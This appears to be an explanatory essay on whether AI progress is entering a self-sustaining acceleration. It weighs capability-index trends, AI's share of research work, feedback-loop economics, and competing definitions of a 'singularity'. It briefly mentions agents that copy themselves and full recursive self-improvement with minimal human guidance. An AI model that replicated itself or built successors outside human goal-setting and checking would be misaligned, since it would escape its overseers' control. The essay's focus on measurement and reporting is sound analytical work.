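Measures of AI itself should react sooner than national statistics. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. With data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch put the pace since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The index therefore shows one acceleration, more than two years ago, and a roughly steady pace since.

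A new acceleration should show up quickly. Suppose the best score typically lies within two points of its trend. If the pace doubled to 28 points a year, the score would be four points above the old trend in less than four months. In the earlier example, a doubling of productivity growth from 1.4% to 2.8% would take about eight years to become equally clear.

Finding the cause would take longer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, looks for a sustained doubling in the rate of progress that is attributable to AI. In its September 2026 system card, it judged that this had not happened. Attribution matters because progress can speed up for other reasons. On the index, the rate nearly doubled in 2024, before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, so AI agents doing research can't explain the start of that acceleration.

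Since then, AI has taken over much more of the research. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* is a September 2026 paper by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others. It cites Anthropic's report that AI systems did 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so an outside check would be valuable.

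A share of 26% could mean only a fairly small speedup. If those tasks used to take 26% of the researchers' time and now take none, while everything else takes as long as before, research goes about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). On the same assumptions, AI would have to do half the work to double the speed. AI may also speed up the tasks that people still do, so the figure doesn't rule out a doubling. Any gain would reach the capabilities index late, because research done in August improves models released months later.

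### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask a more precise question. If the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing, would AI progress still speed up? They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It requires that

(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability) > 1

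Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance, so it doubles when developers need half as much.

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They set the last factor at 6.5, which means doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to Epoch's index. The product passes 1 only if the middle factor is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive. At that rate, each doubling of efficiency doubles research effort, which is just enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

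Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual productivity gain at about 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. In early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies had not clearly found any gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. However, the fourfold figure is for Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their gains. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a separate survey of technical workers, would give only 4% per point.

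The result also depends on the other inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list a 2026 estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still triple, the return to research becomes ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1, and the threshold falls to about 7% per point. The estimated 9% would then be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, but 4% would not. Research inputs may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

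Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to keep rising, because the average since early 2025 may hide larger recent gains. In a note published by METR, the AI evaluation organisation where two of them work, they call the calibration a loose first draft and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration (METR, 2026).

A steady trend in a capabilities index doesn't rule out a transition being under way. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the feedback loop of AI self-improvement with a reproduction number, like the one used for epidemics. The effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next when the number is above 1 and fade when it is below 1. The number can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible. Progress can also be fast while the number is below 1, for example because researchers are already very productive. Measuring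 the separate links in the loop may therefore give earlier warning than measuring the speed of progress.

### Which disagreements are about definitions

While these measurements were still uncertain, several leaders of AI companies said that the transition had begun. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk as saying much the same. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was in the "foothills" of the singularity. Evans and colleagues, who expect the next intelligence explosion to be a society of people and AI agents, write that "in a very real sense" it is already here. They point to the debates inside reasoning models, people who work alongside AI, and agents that copy themselves and cooperate.

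These claims seem to contradict the tests, but they mostly use different criteria.

| Source | What counts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Axios | Machines begin accelerating their own evolution | Altman and Musk say it has begun |
| Evans and colleagues | People and AI agents form new kinds of collective intelligence | Already here, in their view |
| Anthropic | A sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI | Not met in September 2026 |
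| Cunningham and colleagues | AI progress would speed up without more people or computing power | Probably not yet |
| GovAI | Years of AI progress compressed into months or less | A possibility to prepare for |
| Stanford Digital Economy Lab | An economic change at least as great as the Industrial Revolution, but much faster | No decisive evidence |
| Nordhaus | Economic growth above 20% a year | Not near, as of 2017 |

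The rows of this table are consistent with one another. Axios's definition is easy to meet because AI already writes code for its successors. The same article says the industry has not achieved full recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly helps build better successors with minimal human guidance, because people still choose the goals and check the results. METR notes that people also use "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently, some for any feedback from AI to its own development and others only for full autonomy.

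The meaning of "intelligence explosion" varies even more. GovAI's paper uses it to mean years of AI progress happening in months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects AI that can replace human researchers to compress decades of progress across science and technology into years or months. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that reach infinity in a finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. AI progress could therefore meet GovAI's definition without meeting Cunningham and colleagues'.

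The results in the laboratory and economic rows could also continue to differ. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help it to do other valuable work. If only the narrow capabilities accelerated, the change would be dramatic inside AI companies but barely visible in productivity statistics. Whether it counted as a transition would depend on whether a transition is defined by what AI can do or by how much people produce.

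Other disputes are about facts, such as whether AI makes researchers four times as productive or much less, whether algorithmic efficiency grows threefold or tenfold each year, and whether a shortage of computing power will soon limit what automated researchers can achieve. Experiments and company records could settle these questions. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomised trials to measure how much research gains from extra AI capability. They also ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems.

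Hinton and his co-authors want some of this reporting to be compulsory. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), they propose that companies report the share of research that AI does, the pace of progress, how they divide research spending, and how far they use AI in high-stakes research decisions. Outsiders could use the first two figures to check whether progress speeds up as automation increases.

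One test is whether growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, speeds up. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster an 8% chance, that this growth would be three times as fast by 2029. Anyone with the data can score these forecasts in 2029 without first agreeing on a definition of a singularity.
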